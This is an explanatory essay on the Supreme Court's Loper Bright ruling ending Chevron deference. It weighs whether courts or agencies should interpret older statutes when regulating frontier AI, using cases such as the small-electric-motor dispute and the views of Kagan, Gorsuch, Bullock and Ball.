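# Whether Reduced Judicial Deference to Agencies Helps or Harms the Governance of Fast-Moving AI Risk

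## What deference to agencies was, and what replaced it

Judicial deference to agencies means that a court accepts, or gives weight to, a government agency's reading of a statute the agency administers. The best-known form in the United States was Chevron deference, named after the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. For forty years, federal courts that found a statute ambiguous generally had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that requirement on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now work out the best reading for themselves.

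The change affects all federal regulators, and people who work on artificial intelligence policy disagree about what it means. Some welcome it because they want Congress to make policy and courts to settle the law. Others fear that agencies will lose the latitude they need to deal with frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and with catastrophic risks such as mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. A third group doubts that the deference rule makes much difference.

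### From statute to rule to courtroom

Congress usually legislates in general terms and leaves the detail to an agency. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, for example, directs the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for certain electric motors where they are feasible, make economic sense and would save a significant amount of energy. The department sets the efficiency figures in a rule, also called a regulation. A valid rule binds companies much as a statute does.

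The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules. Under its usual procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, and issues a final rule with an explanation that responds to the main objections. A company or campaign group harmed by the final rule may ask a federal court to set it aside. Some statutes send the case straight to a regional court of appeals, while other cases, including Loper Bright, begin in a district court.

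A challenger can argue that Congress never gave the agency the power it used, or can accept that the agency had the power but object to how the agency used it, for instance because the evidence does not support the agency's figures. Section 706 of the APA sets a different test for each argument. Judges "decide all relevant questions of law", including the extent of the agency's power. They overturn its policy choices only if those are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and an agency passes that test if it has given a reasoned explanation for what it did. Chevron deference applied only to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

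### Chevron's two steps

The 1984 case concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed states to treat all the polluting equipment in one plant as a single source. Environmental groups argued that the Act did not permit this.

The Court decided the case in two steps, which lower courts soon used everywhere. At step one, the judge used the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer bound both the court and the agency. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge asked at step two only whether the agency's reading was permissible. If it was, the judge had to uphold it, even if he or she would have read the statute differently. In *Chevron*, the Court found no clear answer in the Act and upheld the bubble.

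In 1984 the Court gave several reasons for deferring to the EPA: an agency administering a statute has to make policy where Congress has left gaps; the regulatory scheme was complex; the EPA had considered the matter in detail; and the agency answered to the public through the President, while judges did not answer to voters. The Court later recast these reasons as a presumption that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute an agency will administer, it expects the agency to resolve it.

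Under *Chevron*, an agency could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another, perhaps after an election, and claim deference for the new one. After *Brand X* (2005), it could even adopt a reading that conflicted with an earlier court ruling, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

The doctrine also had limits, and the Supreme Court kept adding more. Courts deferred mainly to readings that an agency had adopted through notice-and-comment rulemaking or a formal hearing. They did not defer to an agency's reading of a statute that another agency administered, or on questions of great economic and political significance. By 2024 the Supreme Court had not deferred under Chevron for eight years, although the lower courts, bound by its precedents, still did.

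### What Loper Bright held

The case that ended the doctrine concerned a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that required some Atlantic herring boats to carry observers and pay for them. The agency estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by up to a fifth. The fisheries statute let the agency require observers and named three groups of vessels that had to pay for them, but it had no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. A divided court of appeals in Washington found some doubt about what Congress had meant, so it moved to step two and deferred to the agency. A court of appeals in Boston also upheld the rule.

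Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, addressed only whether to overrule Chevron. He left the dispute over who pays for observers to the lower courts.

Roberts's main argument comes from the text of the APA. Section 706 requires courts to decide questions of law and prescribes deferential standards only for policy choices and some findings of fact. He inferred that Congress would have prescribed deference on questions of law if it had wanted it. Roberts also rejected the presumption that had come to justify Chevron, that Congress leaves a statute ambiguous because it wants the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Ambiguity often arises by accident or because legislators never considered the question. Judges had also never agreed on how unclear a statute must be to count as ambiguous, so similar cases could be decided differently. He concluded that every statute has one best meaning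 and that any other reading "is not permissible."

Roberts opened with the Constitution's grant of judicial power, but the holding is that Chevron conflicted with the APA, and the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes it the same way. Because the holding rests on a statute, Congress can in principle change the rule by amending the law. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI published a month before the ruling, thought that Congress could probably write Chevron into law, either for all statutes or for particular ones, though he noted that past attempts had mostly failed. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion that Chevron-style deference violates the separation of powers whatever a statute provides, which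 would prevent Congress from restoring it by legislation. The majority did not adopt his view.

Deciding the case on statutory rather than constitutional grounds also protected older cases. Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) that a constitutional holding would have made the thousands of past decisions that relied on Chevron more vulnerable, because courts would have reached them by an unconstitutional method rather than a merely mistaken one.

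### The questions a court now asks

The Court did not set out a numbered test to replace the two steps. Its opinion does, however, yield a rough order of questions.

A judge starts with precedent. If an earlier court held the agency's action lawful, that holding stands under statutory stare decisis, the principle that courts follow earlier rulings on a statute's meaning. The Supreme Court applied this principle to rulings made under Chevron, including the one about the bubble, and added that reliance on Chevron is not by itself a reason to overrule them. Sohoni finds this part of the opinion muddled, with some justification. A court that called an agency's reading reasonable did not hold that the statute has that meaning, so it is unclear how much of the old ruling still applies if the agency later wants to read the statute differently.

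If there is no precedent, the judge uses grammar, context and the structure of the Act to see whether the text gives a clear answer. This resembles Chevron's step one. If the text was unclear, a judge under Chevron then turned to the agency's reading, whereas a judge now continues interpreting the text.

The statute may turn out to give the agency a choice. Congress can still confer discretion, and when it has done so the court must respect the grant. The majority listed three ways in which Congress does this:

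- It authorises the agency to give meaning to a particular term. A provision of nuclear law, for example, requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase in its regulations.
- It empowers the agency to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase from an 1825 decision.
- It tells the agency to regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Clean Air Act directs the EPA to regulate certain power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

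The Court used the word "expressly" only for the power to define a term. But in all three kinds of delegation, the agency's discretion comes from words Congress wrote rather than from a gap it left, so "express delegation" is a fair name for the group. As Sohoni observes, none of the statutes the Court cited contains a set formula, so Congress need not use particular words to delegate. Once a court finds a delegation, it determines the limits of the agency's authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Within those limits, the agency may make a choice and later change it.

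If there is no delegation, the judge decides afresh which reading is best, which lawyers call de novo review. The agency's view can still carry weight under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), depending on how thorough the agency was, how valid its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent over time. The *Loper Bright* majority described two kinds of agency reading as especially helpful: those that date from about the time of the statute and have not changed since, and those that rest on facts within the agency's expertise. Even these can persuade a court but do not bind it. Bullock writes that Skidmore deference "is not really deference at all", since the judge weighs the agency's argument alongside everybody else's.

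How much power has moved from agencies to courts therefore depends a good deal on how readily judges find that a statute delegates authority to an agency. Thomas Merrill, a Chevron scholar whose analysis Sohoni takes up, argues that defining this category of delegations narrowly would leave agencies little flexibility, while defining it broadly would restore much of what they lost.

### A worked example: the small electric motor

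The Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011) is a good case for comparing the two regimes because the whole dispute was about one definition. In 1992 Congress directed the Department of Energy to consider efficiency standards for "small electric motors". It defined a small electric motor as any "NEMA general purpose alternating current single-speed induction motor", followed by a comma and a requirement that the motor be "built in a two-digit frame number series in accordance with" a 1987 industry publication called MG1. NEMA is the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which wrote MG1. The frame number measures physical size and equals the height of the shaft above the motor's feet, in inches, multiplied by sixteen.

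In 2006 the department made a first finding that standards looked worthwhile. It published a proposed rule in November 2009, held a comment period and a public meeting, and issued the final rule in March 2010, with compliance due from March 2015. The rule covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower to 3 horsepower. NEMA objected that under tables in MG1 a motor counts as small only up to 1 horsepower, or less for slower designs, and that the statutory definition incorporated those limits. Earthjustice, an environmental group, wanted the rule to cover motors with enclosed housings as well. The department declined to add them and kept its 3-horsepower ceiling, and NEMA went to court. The department's calculations included the larger motors, so the entire rule would fall if those were outside the definition.

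Two of the three judges upheld the rule. At step one they found that the definition did not unambiguously contain a horsepower limit. The reference to MG1 came after the comma, in the clause about frame size. Congress had given a horsepower range in figures elsewhere in the same Act, so it could have written one here. A House committee report mentioned motors "of less than one horsepower", but the judges thought a single sentence too weak to outweigh the text. At step two they found the department's reading reasonable. Its staff had found in manufacturers' catalogues that companies, including some NEMA members, were selling motors of up to 3 horsepower in two-digit frames as general-purpose motors.

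Judge Dennis Shedd dissented. He thought the definition was unambiguous and favoured the manufacturers, because he read the words about MG1 as applying to all of it.

Suppose the same dispute first arose after *Loper Bright*. There would be no precedent, and the judges would disagree about the text, as they did in 2011. The department would not get far by claiming delegated discretion over the term, because Congress defined it rather than asking the department to do so. The court would therefore have to decide which reading was best. The catalogue research would earn the department some Skidmore respect, as evidence about the trade from people who know it. But the department made its first finding fourteen years after the Act, so its reading did not date from that time, and NEMA could point to a 2007 document in which the department had described MG1's small motors as stopping at 1 horsepower.

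Bullock uses this case to explain the change, and expects that lawsuits like NEMA's would probably succeed more often without Chevron. That is plausible as a general forecast and can be tested against court records, but this particular rule might well have survived, because the Fourth Circuit majority relied chiefly on text and grammar, which it said strongly supported the department.

The clearer difference is in the department's freedom to change its reading later. The majority expressly declined to rule that the department's reading was the only permissible one. It also left open how far the 1987 edition of MG1 governed the first half of the definition, so that the department could later adopt Earthjustice's view and regulate enclosed motors if conditions changed. A court that must find the single best meaning has less room to leave such a question open, and an agency that wins under the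 new regime may be held to the reading it won with.

Congress could avoid this difficulty by wording the law differently. If the Act had told the department to define "small electric motor" according to its own policy judgement, a court today would ask only whether the department had stayed within that authority. Bullock suggests that Congress could do the same for AI by authorising the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model".

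### Facts and policy, which Loper Bright left alone

*Loper Bright* did not change the lenient review of an agency's factual and policy choices. The Third Circuit later applied both standards in *Zodiac Pool Systems LLC v. US Department of Energy* (2025). Zodiac, a manufacturer, challenged a 2023 rule that required most motors for swimming-pool pumps to run at variable speeds. It argued that the department had no power to regulate these motors, and that the requirement made no sense for one type of pump that runs at a single speed.

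The judges cited *Loper Bright* and said they would decide for themselves whether the department had the authority it claimed. They never reached that question, because Zodiac had asked the department for such standards and had not objected to its authority during the comment period. Their review of the variable-speed requirement was, in their words, "narrow and deferential". The department had explained that a motor set to the right speed wastes less energy than one that runs at full speed while a valve releases the surplus pressure. The judges found that explanation sufficient, and Zodiac lost. A court would review a technical judgement in an AI rule, such as how much testing a developer must do, just as leniently, provided the statute let the agency make that judgement.

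Law is not always easy to separate from policy when an agency applies a statutory phrase to undisputed facts, and lawyers disagree about whether doing so counts as interpretation. In November 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld efficiency standards for gas furnaces and commercial water heaters, but its judges split over how *Loper Bright* applied (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *D.C. Circuit Splits on Application of Loper Bright to Furnace Regulations*, 2025). The industry asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may defer in this situation. In June 2026 the justices set the judgment aside because the government had conceded an error, and they left the deference question open (case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which sided with the industry, *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that in almost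 fifty years courts had hardly ever tested the Energy Department's readings of the efficiency statute, largely because companies had strong incentives to settle.

### Two companion limits on agencies

The major questions doctrine is one of two other doctrines that restrict agencies alongside *Loper Bright*. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject an emissions plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. The Court reasoned that Congress seldom grants such extraordinary power through "modest words" or "vague terms".

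The day before *Loper Bright*, the Court limited agency enforcement in *SEC v. Jarkesy*. It held that a defendant is entitled to a jury trial in federal court when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so the agency may not impose those penalties through its in-house judges. Other agencies face the same obstacle when their penalty cases resemble traditional lawsuits for damages or fraud.

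### Why AI raises the question

Most of the powers that federal agencies could use on AI come from statutes older than the technology. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could act against deceptive advertising made with AI under its power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", words that Bullock dates to 1938. Congress wrote that phrase without language models in mind, so a company can contest the interpretation behind any rule that applies it to them. Under Chevron, an agency in that position had its strongest claim to deference. In the motor case, the Fourth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that deference is "particularly great" on highly technical questions where technology and markets change fast. Justice Elena Kagan had AI in mind when she defended the doctrine at the oral argument in January 2024. An agency that applies an old statute to a new model must now persuade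 a judge that its reading is the best one, unless the statute's words leave the choice to the agency.

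## The case for leaving AI policy to Congress and legal questions to courts

Supporters of *Loper Bright* make arguments from accountability, fair notice and the separation of powers. Each argument bears on what a federal agency may do about frontier models under older statutes, though none is specific to AI.

President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Department of Commerce when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post from the week after the ruling, AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote that the Act plainly allowed this requirement. A later administration might read the same Act, or another old statute, as letting the department forbid a company to train or release such a model.

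That rule would affect a large industry and could also restrict speech and research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, though not its weights (the numbers the model learns in training). US export law once required a licence for encryption software, and a researcher named Bernstein complained that he could not teach or publish his own algorithm. A federal district court sided with him in 1996, although the later proceedings left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher consider government approval of frontier models sound policy, but they conclude that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have to pass a new law to create it.

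Developers would challenge an approval rule at once, and a new President might drop it. Its chances of lasting depend partly on whether its opponents accept that the right body made the decision.

### Accountability

The accountability argument starts with the Constitution, which gives federal lawmaking power to Congress, whose members voters can remove. Under Chevron, legislators could pass a vague statute, leave the hard choice to an agency and avoid blame for the result. If courts no longer accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable, legislators who want a policy have more reason to write it into a bill and vote for it.

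Justice Neil Gorsuch made part of this argument in his Supreme Court concurrence, though he aimed it at judges as much as at agencies. He wrote that judges had invented the presumption behind Chevron because they thought it made for good government, and that unelected judges have no authority to prefer their own ideas to a statute. Ryan Mulvey, who worked on the fishing companies' briefs in the case, goes further in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). Answering James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, who had called the decision "anti-democratic", Mulvey calls Congress the most politically accountable branch and contends that the ruling "forces our representatives to assume responsibility for legislating".

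This argument applies well to a decision to license frontier models. Licensing would give up some economic growth and open research to reduce risk by an amount that experts dispute, and expertise alone cannot determine how much growth and research to give up for that reduction.

Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that agencies answer to the public through the President, as the Court had reasoned in 1984. A commentary published that week by the news outlet MS NOW traced the chain of command at the fisheries service. The commerce secretary appoints its head, subject to the President's approval, and no statute protects that official from dismissal. Kagan's reply is a good answer to the complaint about "unelected bureaucrats", a phrase that appears in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Restoring the Constitution’s Separation of Powers* (2025). It is a weaker answer to the claim that Congress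 is *more* accountable. Voters judge both Presidents and legislators on many issues, and an AI rule will rarely be among the main ones when they judge a President. But a recorded vote on a bill at least shows which legislators supported it.

Kagan's stronger reply is that the power agencies lost went to judges, who never face voters. The majority answered that judges interpret the law and do not make policy, and that Congress can revise a statute if it dislikes the result. But when the text does not settle a question, interpreting the statute can require a policy choice. Kagan pointed out that in *Chevron* itself the plant-wide reading favoured economic growth and the narrower one favoured cleaner air.

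The fishing dispute shows that the decision now lies with the courts. Shapiro and Burrus (2026) report in *Amicus Brief* that after the Supreme Court sent back *Loper Bright*'s companion case, a district judge upheld the agency's observer rule again. Congress had no part in that ruling. Shapiro and Burrus think the judge misapplied *Loper Bright*, and the dispute returned to the court of appeals in Boston.

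Kagan also argued that Congress had accepted Chevron. Legislators passed or renewed hundreds of regulatory statutes over forty years, and she knew of only two that opted out of deference. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 to abolish Chevron never became law. This is limited evidence of acceptance, since most bills fail whatever their merits, and the House of Representatives filed a brief asking the Court to overrule Chevron. The majority regarded Chevron as the Court's own mistake and saw no need to wait for Congress to correct it.

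Mulvey's claim that the ruling forces legislators to act is wrong, because they can leave a vague statute alone and let judges interpret it. The foundation's 2025 article more cautiously described the decision as an opportunity for Congress to reclaim its authority. Kagan's replies do not refute that claim. Congress can use the opportunity without writing every technical detail. It could let the Department of Commerce define "frontier model", as Bullock suggests, and voters could hold members responsible for granting that discretion.

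### Fair notice

People can obey the law only if they can find out beforehand what it requires, and Gorsuch treats such notice as part of due process. He would give a statute the meaning a reasonable reader would have found in its public text when Congress passed it. Under Chevron, an agency could hold people to a less natural reading that it adopted afterwards and could later change, so someone who read the statute carefully and followed it might still break the rules.

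His main example is Thomas Buffington, an Air Force veteran who received disability benefits for an injury. When Buffington returned to active service, the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped the payments, as everyone agreed it could. The statute allowed it to withhold them only while he received active-service pay, but a regulation also required veterans to file a form after leaving service before payments would resume. Buffington did not know this and applied late, and the department paid only part of what it had withheld since he left service. Courts accepted the regulation as a permissible reading of the statute, whether or not it was the best one.

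Gorsuch also objected that, under Chevron, the government had sometimes used doubts about the meaning of a penal statute to penalise conduct that Congress never clearly prohibited. Courts traditionally resolve such doubts in favour of the accused, under the rule of lenity. His objection would matter for AI if breaking a rule on training or release carried criminal penalties.

The argument is stronger for some developers than for others. Gorsuch observed that sophisticated organisations can keep up with changing rules and lobby over them, while ordinary people cannot. Companies that train frontier models employ plenty of lawyers, whereas a university laboratory, or a volunteer who modifies an open model and publishes the result, is closer to Buffington's position.

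Statutes can also be much vaguer than the regulations agencies write under them. Congress once directed two agencies to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon. An air-tour company could not tell from those words how many flights it could run, or at what hours, but a regulation could specify both. Similarly, developers cannot tell from the words "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" how to test a language model before release. A regulation can list the tests, set a computing threshold and a compliance date, and developers can comment on the draft.

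This reply refutes the broad claim that people can learn their duties from the statute alone. A court may also reach its best reading late. In the dispute over small electric motors, judges disagreed about a definition nineteen years after Congress wrote it. A company that had to order equipment in the meantime would have learned more from the department's published rule than from the Act.

But the reply fails in Buffington's case, because the statute gave him no reason to think he needed a form, even though the department had published its regulation. Gorsuch's argument is persuasive when a statute appears to answer a question and an agency later answers it differently. It is much weaker when Congress used a vague phrase that left people guessing until the agency explained it.

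Due process also gives some protection, whether or not courts defer to agencies. In *De Niz Robles v. Lynch* (2015), while Chevron was still in force, an appeals court that then included Gorsuch stopped immigration officials from applying a new interpretation retroactively to a man who had relied on an earlier court ruling. Gorsuch replies that his court could treat only "the symptom, not the disease", since officials remained free to apply the new interpretation to later cases. That is a fair objection to deference in general, but people in those later cases could at least learn of the interpretation in advance.

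### Agencies as judges of their own power

Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas hold that the judicial power in Article III of the Constitution includes the power to resolve legal ambiguities. A judge who must accept an agency's interpretation gives up part of that power, and the agency is usually a party to the case. Gorsuch cites the maxim that nobody may be a judge in his own case. He adds that the framers gave federal judges life tenure and secure salaries because they had seen the King try to control colonial judges. He concludes that litigants are entitled to an independent judge's view of a disputed statute.

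In *Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that deference applied even to ambiguities about the extent of an agency's own authority. The majority in *Loper Bright* called this "perhaps the occasion on which abdication in favor of the agency is least appropriate".

Thomas argued that Chevron gives the executive branch a power that belongs to another branch. In his view, if an agency's binding interpretation is an interpretation of law, the agency is exercising judicial power. If it is a policy choice, as Chevron's defenders usually say, the agency is making law, and the Constitution gives that power to Congress.

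An approval rule for frontier models would raise this kind of dispute. Developers would question whether the old statute lets the department license models at all, and the department would have an interest in the answer. Chevron might not have helped the department much, since courts already withheld deference on questions of great economic and political significance. Chevron could have helped with a smaller step, such as extending a reporting duty to new kinds of developer.

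Kagan argued that judges had never surrendered their role, because they carried out both of Chevron's steps themselves. In her view, a judge who asks whether an agency's interpretation is reasonable is still deciding a question of law, and section 706 of the APA does not specify how strictly judges must review that interpretation. She could cite Chief Justice Roberts, who had written in his *Arlington* dissent that courts respect section 706 when they give Chevron deference. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts answered that judges had always decided legal questions independently, so Congress did not need to tell them to.

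Kagan's account refutes the claim, made in a 2025 article from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, that agencies under Chevron escaped any serious judicial oversight. The Court's own restrictions on deference also count against that claim. But her account does not answer the narrower objection that when a statute had two reasonable readings, an agency could choose the one that gave it more power, and a judge who preferred the other had to uphold the choice.

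That objection is hard to confine to disputes about power, though. The seemingly technical question of whether a 3-horsepower motor counts as "small" determined which products the Department of Energy could regulate. The definition of a frontier model would likewise determine which models an agency could regulate. Anyone who accepts the objection on the large question of licensing will therefore find it difficult to keep judges out of technical definitions.

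If an agency makes law whenever its policy choices bind private companies, Thomas's objection may also apply when Congress explicitly grants the agency discretion. That could endanger even a statute of the kind Bullock suggests. Thomas did not draw this conclusion. He joined in full the majority opinion, which accepts such grants within constitutional limits.

Kagan turned the charge of self-interest against the Court, saying it had given itself the last word on every open question in regulatory law. The comparison with agencies is imperfect, because a judge has no stake in a dispute between a developer and a department. Still, the justices were ruling on how much power courts should have, and they ruled in favour of courts.

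### A supporter's reservations about AI

Ball agrees that *Loper Bright* was correct. He thinks courts should resolve statutory ambiguities, including highly technical ones, and he blames *Chevron* for the unchecked growth of unaccountable agencies. But he expects *Loper Bright* to complicate AI policy.

Ball would like agencies to apply existing law to AI in the fields they already regulate. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration would handle software for autonomous drones, and the Food and Drug Administration would handle AI models in medical devices. Both may have to stretch old statutes. Judges now have more freedom to reject the result, and Ball expects them to interpret the same laws unevenly. He thinks sweeping new AI laws are far more likely to hold the technology back than applying existing ones, although the accountability argument favours new legislation.

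He also fears that agencies will avoid the courts by governing through soft law, meaning guidance and informal requests. He calls this kind of governance "undoubtedly worse than Chevron". Once companies had to report on their frontier models, officials could discuss safety practices with them by email. They might ask a company to change a practice or delay a release until after an election. Ball thinks only the company could sue, and he is not sure on what grounds. Legislators would never have voted on the request, and other developers might never hear of it.

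Congress could reduce the temptation by writing deference into an AI statute. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he would hesitate to support this because he still wants judges to have the final say on what a statute means.

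## The case for giving agencies latitude over a fast-moving technology

Justice Kagan raised AI at the January 2024 U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*. She asked Roman Martinez, who represented one group of fishing companies, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law. The law gave an agency many explicit powers but left gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill a gap when the ordinary methods of interpretation gave no answer.

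Justice Kagan thought Congress would choose "people who actually know about AI", and she said of the justices, "We don't even know what the questions are about AI". Agency officials can also investigate facts, must consult people outside government, and report to an elected President.

Martinez replied that Congress expects courts to "do law and not policy". In his view, Congress has to set the rules for AI and may give agencies some discretion, but judges interpret the law once Congress has written it. He also reminded Kagan that her article from twenty years earlier made clear that Chevron's implied delegation was fictional. She answered that "fictional" is academic language for "presumed".

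Both agreed that Congress makes policy and may explicitly leave choices to an agency. They disagreed about who should fill the gaps in a law when Congress doesn't say.

### Why an AI statute would have gaps

In her Supreme Court dissent, Kagan explained that legislators leave some gaps in statutes on purpose, either because they think the agency is better placed to supply the detail or because they cannot agree and would rather risk letting the agency decide. She attributed other gaps to careless drafting, the limits of language, or problems that nobody could have anticipated when Congress voted.

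The last cause matters most for AI. Bullock describes the technology as poorly understood and, even for a new technology, unusually prone to developing unexpected capabilities. *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* (Amon, 2024) lists terms that judges may have to interpret if Congress does not define them clearly, including "foundation models", "high-risk" uses and "autonomous systems".

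Even an ordinary word in a statute could be ambiguous. Suppose Congress required developers to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before they "release" it. A developer might let its own staff use the model for months, then give access to a dozen corporate customers, and only later sell it to the public. Any of these steps could count as the release. Legislators who were thinking of a chatbot going on sale might never have considered a model used mostly inside the company that built it.

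### Why an agency should fill them

Kagan's first reason is agencies' technical knowledge. The Food and Drug Administration regulates "biological products", including proteins, and once had to decide whether an alpha amino acid polymer was a protein. She wrote that few judges would feel confident answering that question, while the agency has scientists who can.

Agencies also learn from running a programme. When the Fish and Wildlife Service decides whether a population of squirrels is "distinct" enough to protect, it can draw on its decisions about other species, such as the arctic grayling. Agencies can also investigate before they choose a reading of a statute. Medicare adjusts hospital payments for wage levels in a "geographic area", which could mean a city, a county or a metropolitan area. Officials can calculate what hospitals would receive under each reading and consult them.

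An agency could interpret "release" in the same way. It could ask developers who uses their models before the models go on sale, test whether internal use creates the dangers Congress had in mind, and estimate the cost of earlier testing. A court mostly sees what the parties present. The agency would still have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is a policy choice. At the argument, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said that Chevron did "very important work" in keeping courts away from such choices.

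Under Chevron, the agency could also have changed its reading of the statute. It might at first have treated only public sale as a release, and later covered internal use if evidence of harm emerged. That would have required another round of notice and comment, but not a new Act. Martinez's view, which largely prevailed, was that a statute has "one fixed meaning". If the courts settle on public sale, Congress has to amend the law to cover anything earlier. The argument requires only that agencies can revise a reading faster than Congress can amend a statute.

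If all this is right, a legal rule that lets agencies' reasonable readings of statutes stand should produce regulation that fits the technology better and arrives sooner. This is a good argument about which institution has the better tools, but it does not establish that an agency will use them.

### Lost cases and unwritten rules

Bullock predicted that the end of Chevron would lead to "fewer and less aggressive regulations". Challengers would find it easier to overturn some rules in court. Agencies might never write others, because they would hesitate to adopt a controversial reading of a statute that a judge could reject. Amon feared that this chilling effect could leave a "policy vacuum" at a critical time for the technology.

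A modest drop in an agency's chances of winning in court can change which rule it publishes. Suppose a broad rule would do twice as much good as a narrow one, and the narrow one would survive a lawsuit nine times in ten. If the broad rule would survive seven times in ten, it is the better choice, with an expected value of 1.4 against 0.9. If it would survive only four times in ten, its expected value falls to 0.8, and the agency publishes the narrow rule instead. The agency then probably wins in court, but the public has still lost the broader rule, so a count of court decisions can miss much of the chilling effect.

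Some evidence suggests that agencies have changed how they work. Ryan Mulvey, who welcomes the end of Chevron, writes in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Ryan Mulvey on Loper's Impact on Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies increasingly ask, before issuing a rule, whether a court would accept their interpretation as the best one. Porter Wright's *The Chevron aftershock* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes agencies as adjusting rather than retreating, in particular by building a fuller record to support their rules. Both accounts fit Bullock's prediction that agencies would become more careful, but they are not evidence that an agency has given up a rule on AI.

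Whether caution does harm also depends on what the agency gives up. Mulvey would say that an agency *should* drop a reading that is not the best one. Bullock acknowledges that people who want light regulation of AI should welcome the change. Only people who think the abandoned rule would have been good will see the chilling effect as a harm, and for frontier models, whether the rule would have been good depends on how large the risks are.

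Amon also concedes that the loss of Chevron disrupts AI regulation less than fields such as environmental and health policy, because agencies in those fields had relied on Chevron for decades, while AI regulation had hardly begun in 2024. He expected non-legislative action, such as Federal Trade Commission settlements over data privacy, to keep shaping AI policy while Congress debated.

### Proposals for keeping some latitude

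Supporters of agency latitude mostly want Congress to restore part of what agencies lost. Bullock suggests two ways to do this. Congress could write Chevron into individual statutes, or it could explicitly give an agency discretion over a term such as "frontier model", which he thinks would be less controversial. Martinez told the justices that Congress could not write Chevron into law at all, because that would take a core power from the courts. Explicit discretion avoids that dispute because the majority accepted it.

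A drafter using that method has to know in advance which words will matter. Congress could say that "release" means whatever the agency defines it to mean, but only if somebody noticed that the word was a problem, and Kagan's point was that legislators cannot foresee the problems. A general power to fill in the details would cover more of them. Lawyers are still working out how far courts may go in finding delegations that Congress did not spell out. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* (2026) recommends an article on the subject by Matthew Stephenson of Harvard Law School.

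Kelsey Quinn goes further in New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*, proposing a federal AI agency with powers that are explicit but flexible enough to keep up with the industry. She would also have Congress restore Chevron at least in part. Her call for clear statutory definitions of AI terms is hard to reconcile with her claim that Congress lacks the knowledge to write clear and comprehensive AI laws. The proposed agency could draft those definitions if Congress gave it that job.

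Murdick and Daniels (2024), in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts*, a commentary for Fortune, are less attached to deference. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote that the ruling had weakened agencies at a time when a partisan Congress could hardly write unambiguous laws on complex technologies, yet they ended by calling it an opportunity for more agile governance. They made three proposals:

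- Companies should report incidents involving their AI systems to regulators or to a neutral body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A phased amnesty would encourage them to report their own mistakes, and the public could file reports too.
- Agencies should apply the powers they already have before seeking new regulations, and draw on private expertise without letting industry capture them. Policymakers and judges should learn the basics of AI.
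- The government should put more effort into research, talent and start-ups than into defensive measures such as export controls, which may only slow China for a while.

The reporting proposal would do the most to support Kagan's argument, because officials can interpret a statute in light of the facts only if someone reports those facts to them. The advice to rely on existing powers is harder to follow now, and Murdick and Daniels themselves expected the ruling to raise questions about what those powers allow.

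### Knowing the technology and knowing the statute

An engineer who understands how a model works may not know what Congress meant by "release". The Supreme Court majority held that agencies have "no special competence" in resolving statutory ambiguities and that courts do. It added that judges had handled technical statutes before 1984.

Kagan called the claim about competence "malarkey". She argued that by the time a judge deferred under Chevron, the remaining question was rarely legal. For example, knowing how to read a statute does not help much in deciding how different two groups of squirrels must be to count as distinct.

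Her reply works for questions about squirrels and proteins, but Chevron covered every kind of ambiguity. In the motor case, the judges argued over what came before and after a comma, where engineers have no advantage. The fishing dispute didn't depend on marine biology either. Martinez asked whether anyone really thought Congress had presumed that the agency would decide who pays for observers. The argument from expertise therefore supports deference only on technical questions, which is a narrower rule than the one the Court abolished.

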